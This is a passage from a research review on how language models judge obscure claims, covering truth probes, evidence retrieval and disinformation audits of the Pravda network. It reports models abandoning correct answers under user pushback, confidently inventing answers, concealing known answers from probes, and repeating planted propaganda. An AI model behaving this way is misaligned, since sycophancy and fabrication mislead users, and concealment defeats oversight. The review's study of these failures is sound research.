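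The user's tactics made little difference. Simply repeating the wrong answer worked in 15.0% of conversations across all types of question, slightly more often than adding emotional appeals or fallacious arguments. When models conceded and didn't recover by the end, they had first given in after the first push 84% of the time.

Uncertainty also makes models easier to sway on some exam questions. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-5.4's uncertainty by asking it each multiple-choice question 50 times. They then suggested a new, wrong option and asked whether it would switch. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time if its 50 answers had all been the same and 21.9% if they had varied. On medical diagnosis questions, the rates were close, at 16.6% and 18.1%. GPT-5.4 switched more often when the suggestion was plausible, and rumours about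 a real councillor and a real vote usually are plausible.

Some models abandon correct answers under pressure, and not only in languages where they are less accurate. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) tested models in six languages by having a user object to each answer without proposing another. GPT-5.4 mini dropped 21–23% of its correct answers, depending on the set of questions, and changed about two-thirds of its wrong ones. The second figure isn't necessarily a fault, because changing a wrong answer after an objection is often reasonable. On one set, Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English, its most accurate language, but only 10% in Japanese, its least accurate. More training text in a language may give a model more facts without making it more likely to keep a correct answer when a user objects.

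A model that has no information about Hale may do worse still. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a commercially deployed model that runs on the user's device on 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model confidently invented answers to 69.1% of them, while three comparable small models did so for roughly 7% to 26%. It refused almost none of the questions that did have answers, so any test without false premises would make its readiness to answer look like a strength.

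## Do models represent truth internally for claims they have rarely seen?

A model that invents an answer about Hale might still have the right dates stored. Researchers can't tell from its text, so they look for evidence in its activations using linear probes. These probes separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly when the facts are simple and familiar. They do worse on obscure facts, where some of what they detect is only that a name is familiar or a sentence plausible. Much of the remaining signal is also present in the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, so researchers often don't need a probe to find it.

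None of these studies used political claims that are rarely rebutted. Their statements are about topics such as city locations, medicines, chemical symbols and logic exercises, so the results apply to council votes only by analogy. Servedio (2025) similarly objects that earlier work often relied on unrealistic synthetic statements.

### Finding a truth direction

The usual method starts with a large set of short statements whose truth is known, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Researchers run each one through a model and record the activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers, **h**, at each layer. The simplest probe subtracts one average from another:

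**w** = (mean of **h** over true statements) − (mean of **h** over false statements).

This **w** is the truth direction. To classify a new statement, researchers calculate **w** · (**h** − **m**), where **m** is the average of **h** over the training statements. A higher score means the statement is more likely to be true. Other probes, such as logistic regression, choose **w** differently but use it in much the same way.

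Researchers then test the probe on new subjects, because a probe trained only on cities might have learned something specific to geography. If it also separates true from false statements about animals or inventors, it has probably learned something more general.

A probe could create a pattern that the model does not have. To check this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random numbers. Four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 AUROC on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 with the original weights.

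Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2024) reported directions in model activations that tracked truth across topics and sentence structures. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that some earlier probes failed on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." *Truth Is Universal* (2024), by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, proposes that one direction follows truth whatever the wording, while another reverses when the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements would pick up both, and so could fail on negated ones.

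Whether a direction still works on negated statements also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The bar was low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success.

If truth-tracking generalises, a probe trained on claims about cities should also work on claims about Tarnbridge. It should score "Hale had left the council before the library vote" higher than "Hale cast the deciding vote to close the library", as long as the model has learned both dates. If it hasn't, the probe should score near chance whether or not truth-tracking generalises, so a fair test must first establish what the model has learned.

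### Facts that the model knows and facts that it doesn't

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, came closest to doing this. The study used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and found a single direction from the differences between their activations. These are the AUROC scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model:

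| Statements | Single direction | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.656 | not given |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The CounterFact dataset includes many obscure facts, such as the mother tongue of a minor historical figure. Vicidomini concludes that a model's internal representations of true and false statements separate well for facts the model has learned but overlap for those it hasn't.

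The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. At one point the paper describes CounterFact as facts that the model often knows, but the model completed only 64 of 200 CounterFact prompts (32%) correctly. The paper also compares different collections, which vary in subject and wording as well as in how well the model knows them. The lowest score for a single collection is on TruthfulQA, whose falsehoods are popular misconceptions that people have rebutted many times. TruthfulQA should have scored well if rebuttals made falsehoods easy to separate from truths. The mixed set suggests another reason for low scores, that one direction has to work for many kinds of fact. A full probe, which can combine directions, still reached 0.841 on that set.

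A short calculation shows that the CounterFact scores can't come only from the facts the model could produce. Suppose a probe separates a share *k* of the facts perfectly and does no better than guessing on the rest. A true statement can then fail to outrank a false one only when both concern unknown facts, and that happens half the time, so the highest possible AUROC is

1 − (1 − *k*)² / 2.

With *k* at 0.32, the limit is 0.77. Both measured scores are higher, and the full probe's 0.854 would require *k* to be about 0.46. One explanation is that the model can identify correct answers it cannot generate. Vicidomini counted a fact as known only if the answer appeared within the first eight tokens of generated text, so the 32% is a minimum. The other is educated guessing, since a model with no training data about a particular person with a French name can still assign a higher probability to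 "French" than to "Finnish" as that person's mother tongue.

Vicidomini repeated the CounterFact test on 14 small models. Within the Qwen, Llama and Granite families, models that could complete more of the facts generally separated true from false better. This relation was weaker between families. Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-3B each completed 38% of the prompts, but their full probes scored 0.759 and 0.882.

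Two other studies differ on how much activations reveal about obscure subjects. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) fitted linear models to language models' activations to estimate economic statistics, using only a few dozen labelled examples. The estimates were often more accurate than the language models' written answers, particularly for less common statistics. In most cases they were also more accurate for smaller areas, even when the linear model was trained only on larger ones. This is the closest any of the work comes to local facts. The result held for language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

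By contrast, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations were almost useless for predicting whether a model's answer would be correct. Compared with the best prediction from prompt features, they raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points overall and lowered it by 2.5 points on obscure items. Both differences are within the noise. The paper argues that a model's own processing determines whether it refuses a question or invents an answer, so its activations must reflect which it will do. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world, which the model need not represent.

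The results may differ because economic statistics, unlike many other facts, can be estimated. Someone who knows that a region is prosperous can make a decent guess at incomes in one of its counties, but has no similar basis for guessing how a councillor voted on a particular evening.

### Claims that take some working out

The Hale story poses another problem for a probe, because the model has to combine two dates. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested how well truth directions work when a claim requires extra steps. They based all six of their tasks on knowing which country a city is in, so that missing facts could not explain a failure. The easiest statements gave one fact. Others negated a fact, joined two facts with "and", or gave a count, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names.

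In Llama-3.1-8B's later layers, a probe trained on single facts also worked on negated and joined statements, but it did much worse on counts over five cities. In some early layers, it misclassified nearly every negated statement. A probe trained on a harder task, counts over two cities, still scored only 0.57 on five-city counts. One trained on five-city counts scored 0.82, so the activations did separate true counts from false ones, but along a different direction.

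This makes a failed test hard to interpret. If a probe trained on cities scored near chance on the Hale story, the model might never have combined the dates, or it might have combined them and represented the result in a way the probe doesn't detect. We also don't know whether comparing two dates is more like joining two facts, where transfer worked, or like counting, where it didn't.

The results also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth direction for simple facts became nearly perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Probes trained on arithmetic also worked better on simple facts when the prompt asked for a judgment. Researchers may therefore reach different conclusions about the same model depending on whether they only show it statements or ask it to check them.

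### Familiarity can look like truth

Because models are more often right about famous people and places, a probe trained to separate correct from incorrect answers may learn to detect familiarity.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by their cause. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its prediction changed. A large change meant that the error came from something the model associated with the subject, as when it gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, while a small change meant that the answer had little to do with the subject.

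Existing detection methods identified Llama's unconnected guesses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but their AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors based on an association. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. They acknowledge that some of the similarity between correct answers and association errors follows from how they sorted them, but interventions on other parts of the model showed the same pattern.

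The mix of errors depended heavily on how famous the subject was. For the least-visited subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of Llama's answers were unconnected guesses, 1% were association errors and 5% were correct. For the most-visited, the figures were 34%, 14% and 52%. A detector that rejected every answer about the least-visited subjects would be right 95% of the time without any information about truth, but it would also reject the 5% of answers that were correct.

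A familiarity detector would fail on claims about Hale whether or not the councillor appeared in the model's training data. If Hale did not appear, true and false claims about the councillor would be equally unfamiliar. If the training data included many articles about Hale and the library, the rumour would seem as familiar as a fact because the model already strongly associates the two.

Unfamiliar material in a prompt can also change a model's answers about other things. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 open models on true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Before each question, it inserted 100 statements that were neither true nor false in the real world. Some were about well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, and others were about invented places such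 as Norminsk. In the city tests, when the inserted statements were about invented places, the median model stopped accepting about half of the true statements it had accepted before. The share was 27% for places from well-known fiction, or 17% when the inserted statements were correct within the fiction.

The experiment varied the familiarity of the inserted statements, not of the claims under test. The evidence about obscure claims themselves is only exploratory. When the researchers looked for themes among the statements that models stopped accepting, they found rare or obscure concepts for 15 of the 21 models.

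Dies and colleagues also ran a version with probes, in which under 8% of judgments changed. Here they did not show the models the inserted statements before each claim. They kept the activations and retrained the probe with those statements labelled as true. The small effect therefore shows that the probe was stable. It doesn't show that the models still represented the truth internally when their answers changed, and it is weak evidence of how they respond to unfamiliar text.

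### Controls for familiarity and wording

The best protection against these confounds is to match true and false statements so closely that only their truth differs. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) did this with logic exercises. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. They made some of the false conclusions by swapping two parts of the true one, so both versions contained the same words.

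They also ran the probe with the premises removed. A conclusion can't be checked without its premises, so a probe that still succeeds must be detecting plausibility or wording. The probe often did succeed, scoring 0.817 across all the exercises, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. It easily spotted conclusions made false by adding a negation, scoring 0.933 from the sentence alone. When the false version only exchanged who did what to whom, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. That difference is good evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

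Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general way to report such results. Let *F* be the floor, the score available from simple features of the input, and *C* the ceiling, the best score that anyone could get from all of it. A probe with score *P* has then recovered

(*P* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

of the room between them. Using Villuri and colleagues' scores without premises as the floor and 1.0 as the ceiling, the probe recovered 79% of the room across all the exercises and 79% on the swapped roles. The raw gaps, 0.145 and 0.323, make the two results look much further apart.

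Where activations are measured also affects the score. Vicidomini recorded them at the full stop because it is identical in both sentences of a pair. The score at the input layer was therefore exactly 0.5, as it should be before the model has computed anything. Without the full stop, the last word differed between the sentences, and the average score at the input layer rose to 0.534.

Researchers also need to ensure that no name appears in both the training and test sets. In one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the identifier a question was about was enough by itself to predict Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.98. A probe trained on several false rumours about Hale could do just as well by learning to associate the name with falsehood.

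For the library story, a suitable pair would be "Hale left the council before the library vote" and "The library vote came before Hale left the council." Both sentences mention the same person and events, and both sound ordinary. A classifier that used only the text should score about 0.5 on a large set of such pairs, if the researchers varied which wording was true. A probe that did clearly better would be detecting something the model had learned about the order of events.

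### Is the knowledge really hidden?

Even a well-controlled probe may detect only what can already be found in the model's output. Gekhman and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that probes can detect more, since theirs ranked answers better than any output-based method did. They kept subjects and answers used in training out of the test set, and trained mostly on facts the models could already produce. They also compared answers to the same question, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting which questions are easier.

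One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Asked whether each candidate answer was true, Gemma-2-9B gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a probability of 0.98. But the probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

Villuri and colleagues argue that most "hidden" knowledge is not actually hidden. Qwen3-0.6B answered yes to all 1,200 of their main exercises, half of which had false conclusions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But its score for YES minus its score for NO, *m*, tended to be higher when the conclusion was true. This measure, which Ahmad and colleagues used with TRUE and FALSE, ranked true conclusions above false ones with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. The model answers yes whenever *m* is above zero, as it was for every exercise. Raising the cut-off to about 2.9 increased accuracy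 to 81% without access to the activations. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect, mostly by moving *m* towards zero.

In the terms used for Hale, this is an expression failure, though a single number largely corrects it. The failure also shrank with model size, and in an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 the probe's lead over *m* was only 0.008.

However, a badly placed cut-off cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they scored rankings, which don't change when the same amount is added to every score. The disagreement more likely comes from differences in the tasks and the wrong answers. Villuri and colleagues supplied every premise in the prompt, while Gekhman and colleagues' models had to recall facts. Gekhman and colleagues also took their wrong answers from the models' own output, so these were errors the models were already prone to make.

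The measured advantage of using an internal direction also depends on the method it is compared with. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, fitted a direction to 50 examples and used it to choose between multiple-choice answers. It chose correctly on 72–81% of TruthfulQA questions, while choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability was correct on 29–40%. On science questions, the lead was smaller, at 10 to 32 percentage points. But answer probability is a weak baseline. In tests by Gekhman and colleagues, asking the model whether an answer was true ranked answers better than probability did in every setting.

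When Armstrong and colleagues fitted the direction to science questions, it improved TruthfulQA scores in three small models by only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 points for a direction fitted to TruthfulQA itself. The larger gain probably doesn't come from a general representation of truth, and some of it may come from learning how that benchmark phrases its correct answers.

Much of what probes detect also shows in how confident a model's output is. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the confidence of a model's output removed 60.3% of the signal from probes, averaged over 14 models. These are the gains from activations in three studies with stronger comparisons than answer probability alone:

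| Study and task | Compared with | Gain from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues, recalled facts, 7–9 billion parameters | Best output-based ranking | 14–57% (relative) |
| Gekhman and colleagues, recalled facts, Qwen3-32B | Best output-based ranking | 12.5% (relative) |
| Villuri and colleagues, logic, Qwen3-0.6B | Yes-or-no score | 0.076 AUROC |
| Villuri and colleagues, logic, Qwen3-8B | Yes-or-no score | 0.008 AUROC |
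| *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, identifiers | Combined output features | 0.002–0.004 AUROC |
| *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, multiple choice | Combined output features | 0.029–0.060 AUROC |

The gains are mostly positive but small, and they are largest for facts that a model must recall. A council vote is such a fact, so it remains an open question whether models have hidden knowledge about such claims. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot examine the activations of the leading commercial models.

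Probes may be more useful for the narrower purpose of telling whether a model is withholding an answer or doesn't know it. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) borrowed a police method for testing suspects, presenting the true detail among plausible decoys and looking for a stronger response to it. Across eight open models, a probe was 70–87% accurate at identifying the answer that the model recognised, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, accuracy was 28–40%. The signal stayed strong when a model concealed an answer it knew, but fell to the level of an unknown question after researchers removed the knowledge from the model.

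Someone could apply this to Tarnbridge by listing four councillors and asking which cast the deciding vote. But if Hale was the best known, the model might respond most strongly to that name simply because it was familiar.

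## Does web search or supplied evidence close the gap?

A simpler way to test for missing knowledge is to give the model the facts and ask again. If models judge African claims worse than American ones only because they know less about Africa, good evidence for both should make the scores equal. If a gap remains, the models must also be worse at reading or reasoning about one set of claims.

If evidence closes the gap, the test still can't show whether the model lacked the fact or had stored it but couldn't retrieve it, because evidence helps equally in both cases. The content of the evidence also matters. The model has to work out that the story is false from two news reports that give the dates of Hale's departure and the library vote, but it can simply read the verdict in a fact-check's headline. Web search might return either of these, or only the rumour.

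### Statements from six regions

Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B on 600 statements from 2017 to 2023, 100 from each of six regions. The 300 false statements came from the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP, and the 300 true ones from leading news outlets. The researchers counted North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South. Each model judged the statements from memory, then with tools for looking up Wikipedia pages, and then with the source article supplied. These are the shares it judged correctly:

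| Model and region | From memory | With Wikipedia | With the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, North | 74.7% | 42.3% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o, South | 55.3% | 23.3% | 97.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, North | 92.0% | 63.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, South | 77.7% | 34.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3, North | 89.0% | 88.3% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.3, South | 75.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% |

Supplying the article removed nearly all of the gap between Northern and Southern statements, as we would expect if the models had lacked the facts or failed to retrieve them. With the article, the South trailed by six statements out of 300 for GPT-4o, four for Llama and two for Claude, and differences that small could be due to chance. The paper's summary says that models did substantially better on Northern statements in every condition, but that is true only of the first two.

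The test was easy, though, because each false statement came with the fact-check that rebutted it, while each true one came with the news report it was taken from, often word for word from the headline or opening lines. A model could score well just by distinguishing fact-checks from news reports.

Wikipedia, surprisingly, lowered every model's score. It also doubled Claude's regional gap, from 14 points to 29, and widened Llama's from 14 to 16, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 19. Coelho and colleagues point out that GPT-4o and Claude did worse than random guessing between "true" and "false" would have done. But they counted the answer "unclear" as wrong, and their published counts show that abstentions caused almost all of the decline:

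| Model | Certainty rate, memory | Certainty rate, Wikipedia | Selective accuracy, memory | Selective accuracy, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 34% | 94% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 53% | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 | 99% | 96% | 83% | 84% |

When the models gave a verdict, they were as accurate as before. GPT-4o and Claude apparently declined to answer when they searched and found no evidence. GPT-4o's abstentions on true statements rose from 75 to 213, probably because many of the statements were news items too minor for an encyclopedia. If Wikipedia covers the North more fully, such abstentions would widen the gap even if the models reasoned equally well about every region. Coelho and colleagues also blame Wikipedia's generality, but they don't break the abstentions down by region. GPT-4o's biggest drop was in Europe, from 76% to 33%, which fits poorly with the idea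 that fuller coverage of the North widens the gap.

The way models searched may have contributed too. They could look up pages only by name, and the prompt forbade them to explain their verdicts. In one case, GPT-4o judged a claim that Vladimir Putin had criticised the lifestyle of "rich Africans". It opened Putin's page, asked for two sections that didn't exist, read the one on his public image and answered "false". The verdict was right, but failing to find the remark in one section of an encyclopedia article is weak evidence that Putin never made it.

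### When the evidence includes the verdict

The most quoted figures on supplied evidence come from a much larger American study, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It tested 15 models, all released by March 2025, on claims PolitiFact had checked since 2007. The standard models judged about 12,300 claims, and the costlier reasoning and search models judged about 6,100 of them. Models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", or say they lacked enough information. The study scored them by macro-F1, which gives each rating equal weight.

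From memory, the standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. The six-point scale makes these scores look worse than they are, since earlier research found that GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate when it only had to label PolitiFact claims true or false. Reasoning added little, with an average gain of 0.06 where it helped, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse with it.

DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from web search as moderate, but the effect varied greatly by company. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, while Google's models did worse with it.

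The largest gains came from a database of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. For each claim, the researchers retrieved the three, six or nine most similar summaries and put them in the prompt. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, and the average improvement across models was 233%. The researchers conclude that models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by how they reason over it.

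The experiment can't support the second half of that conclusion, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The summary for the claim in question was among the first six 98% of the time, so a model only had to find it and copy the rating. A simple program that always did this would have scored about 0.98, better than any of the models. The models would also have scored just as high if PolitiFact had been wrong about every claim, as long as the researchers graded them against the same verdicts. A better test of truth-tracking would leave out the verdict, or pair sound evidence with a wrong verdict and see which the model followed.

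OpenAI's models probably gained from search for much the same reason. With search, GPT-4o linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini did so in 44%. Google's models almost never cited a page. Search engines can find a rebuttal only if somebody has written one, which may be why search had mixed effects in the local tests by Yao and colleagues and Gao and colleagues.

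### Evidence without the verdict

Shah, whose study appeared in November 2026, did leave the verdict out. The evidence again came from fact-checking articles, but GPT-4o mini first deleted every sentence that stated or strongly implied a conclusion. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then judged 190 claims in each of four languages:

| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B correct | Qwen 2.5 7B correct |
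|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Evidence didn't close the gap here. Comparisons between the languages are rough, because the share of claims labelled "refuted" ranged from 57% in German to 95% in English. The scoring is also unclear. Shah says that only refuted claims counted, but Llama's German score corresponds to 134 correct answers out of 190, and only 109 of the German claims were labelled refuted.

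The translated rows are more informative because they use the same claims. Translation raised Llama's score on the Romanian claims by 33 points. A shortage of facts can't explain such a gain, so Llama must have handled the Romanian text badly. But caution may account for some of the difference. None of the claims was true, so Llama would have lost marks if it answered "not enough evidence" more often in Romanian.

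Larger models probably have less trouble. But Azime and colleagues found a 6-point gap for GPT-5.2 on translated health claims, and missing evidence can't explain that gap either, because they supplied the documents.

Shah also tested the models with damaged evidence. Mixing in unrelated sentences lowered Llama's German score only slightly, from 70.5% to 66.8% at the milder of two settings. Deleting random sentences lowered it to 49.5%. Changing details in the sentences most relevant to the claim did the most damage, lowering the score to 30.5% in German and from 80.0% to 22.1% in English. At the more severe setting, the English score fell to 16.8%.

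Two other models rated Llama's explanations, judging only how well it had used the evidence it was given. One of them, DeepSeek R1, lowered its average mark for the English explanations from 19 to 15.5 out of 25 under the most severe edits, a much smaller fall than in accuracy. Shah suspects that such judges miss errors, but Llama may simply have followed the altered text faithfully, as the models in *Polistemics* did when Peters and colleagues swapped the parties' positions. If so, someone who changed the date of Hale's departure in a supplied news report could probably change the model's verdict.

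### A vetted archive or the open web?

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of evidence for a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland was preparing for a referendum on 29 August 2026 on whether to resume membership talks. Google's Gemini models answered each of 287 questions in Icelandic twice, once from an archive of about 670 vetted articles and once from the open web. Five students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the 574 answers.

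| Reviewers' judgment | Archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, all answers | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Factually accurate, where it answers the question | 89% | 85% |
| At least one source flagged | 6% | 35% |

The archive dated from 2011 to 2013, so it often had nothing on the current debate. Of the evaluations that marked one of Gemini's archive answers as failing to address the question, 87% were of answers that included a disclaimer about insufficient material. Abstaining was probably the right response in these cases.

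Gemini nearly always found something on the open web, but the reviewers often didn't trust it. Of their 110 complaints about web pages, 87 were that a source was untrustworthy and 23 that it was irrelevant. The 35% for web pages isn't comparable with the 6% for archive articles, because reviewers could flag archive articles only for being out of date. In most cases, only one reviewer judged the source.

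Instructions to weigh the reliability of sources had little effect. The prompt told Gemini to prefer reputable sites and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan pages. In a separate experiment, listing trusted sites in the prompt raised those sites' share of citations from 12% to only 21%. Readers would struggle to spot the weak sources from the text alone, because answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others, and reviewers did not find a significantly higher rate of invented facts in them.

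Small technical changes affected the model's citations more than expected. The service did not cite RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in any of its 287 web answers. In the list experiment, the same model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The experiment differed from the service mainly in asking for citations in a structured format and in running a few days apart.

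Icelandic has only about 370,000 speakers, which limits how much good material a search can find. Good material is much easier to find on American politics. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99% of the sources cited in DeVerna and colleagues' tests were rated generally credible. Those ratings cover whole websites, so they are less demanding than the Icelandic reviews of individual pages.

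### Data voids and the Pravda network

In a data void, there is so little reliable text on a topic that anyone who publishes on it can dominate the search results. A claim can lack rebuttals without being in a data void, if good reporting on the subject exists. The Hale story would be in a data void if the local paper's reports were behind a paywall and the Facebook post were the only public page about the vote.

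The best-known attempt to exploit data voids is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts their number at 150 and reports that they republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, intended for chatbots rather than people. This tactic is known as LLM grooming.

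Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to UNITED24 Media, they tested each chatbot on 15 claims, each worded in an innocent, a leading and a malicious way, for 450 answers in total. Of these, 56 linked to the network's own articles. By May 2025, NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) put the failure rate at 24%, counting answers that didn't respond to the claim as failures.

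Planted articles could reach a chatbot through its search results or its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, reports removing the network's sites from the training text to reduce the second risk. Slocum and colleagues' models came to treat false claims as true after training on thousands of documents, and the network's 3.6 million articles a year could supply that many for at least some claims. The audits don't establish which route a falsehood took, though links to the articles in chatbots' answers suggest that it came through search.

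### How often do planted claims get through?

Later audits found much lower rates than NewsGuard's. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test on 22 April 2025 in which researchers repeatedly gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the Pravda network, mostly while casting doubt on it. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation.

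All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from the ten prompts about narrower claims, such as details of supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, and none came from the three about claims that major news organisations had widely rebutted. This is close to a comparison between claims that were heavily rebutted and claims that were not, although the narrow prompts also matched the wording of Pravda stories, which would help a search engine find them. The researchers conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does, but the two explanations overlap, since planted articles are most likely to be found in a data void.

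In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) reports that only two links in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests on the war in Ukraine led to the Pravda network. Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to malicious ones.

In the largest study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Even when a question came from a Kremlin narrative, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with that narrative, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits overstated the problem by using too few questions.

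An average over thousands of questions can hide what happens on obscure ones. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested only claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search, each gave 128 answers about false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

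Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. For example, when asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village, Mistral answered that it had. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. When GDI put the same question to Mistral eight times, the answers ranged from accepting the claim to finding no evidence for it.

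Demos also studied claims from a Russian front organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one in six answers supported or amplified them and 52% rebutted them outright. The table sets the rates side by side, with GDI's recalculated as shares of all answers:

| Test | Answers | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, ten chatbots | 450 | Repeated the claim | 33% |
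| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, four chatbots | 416 | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Demos, five models | 3,000 | Supported or amplified the claim | about 17% |
| GDI, Claude Sonnet 5 | 128 | Presented the claim as true | about 20% |
| GDI, Mistral Large | 128 | Presented the claim as true | about 34% |
| Greene and Shapiro, five models | nearly 90,000 | Agreed with the narrative | under 10% |

These results are compatible if planted claims rarely reach the models' answers on well-covered subjects but often do on obscure ones. Models, wording and definitions also differed between tests, so obscurity may not be the main reason for the differences in results. None of the tests included a matched set of true claims that only obscure sources had reported.

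Data voids don't explain all citations of unreliable sources. In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. Latvian has by far the least text of the three, so the quality of the sources depended more on who publishes in a language than on how much text it has. Hostile sources also appeared most often on well-documented topics, the opposite of what we would expect if data voids were the cause. The Pravda network made up 1% of the hostile sources, far behind overt state media, and the answers were generally factual.

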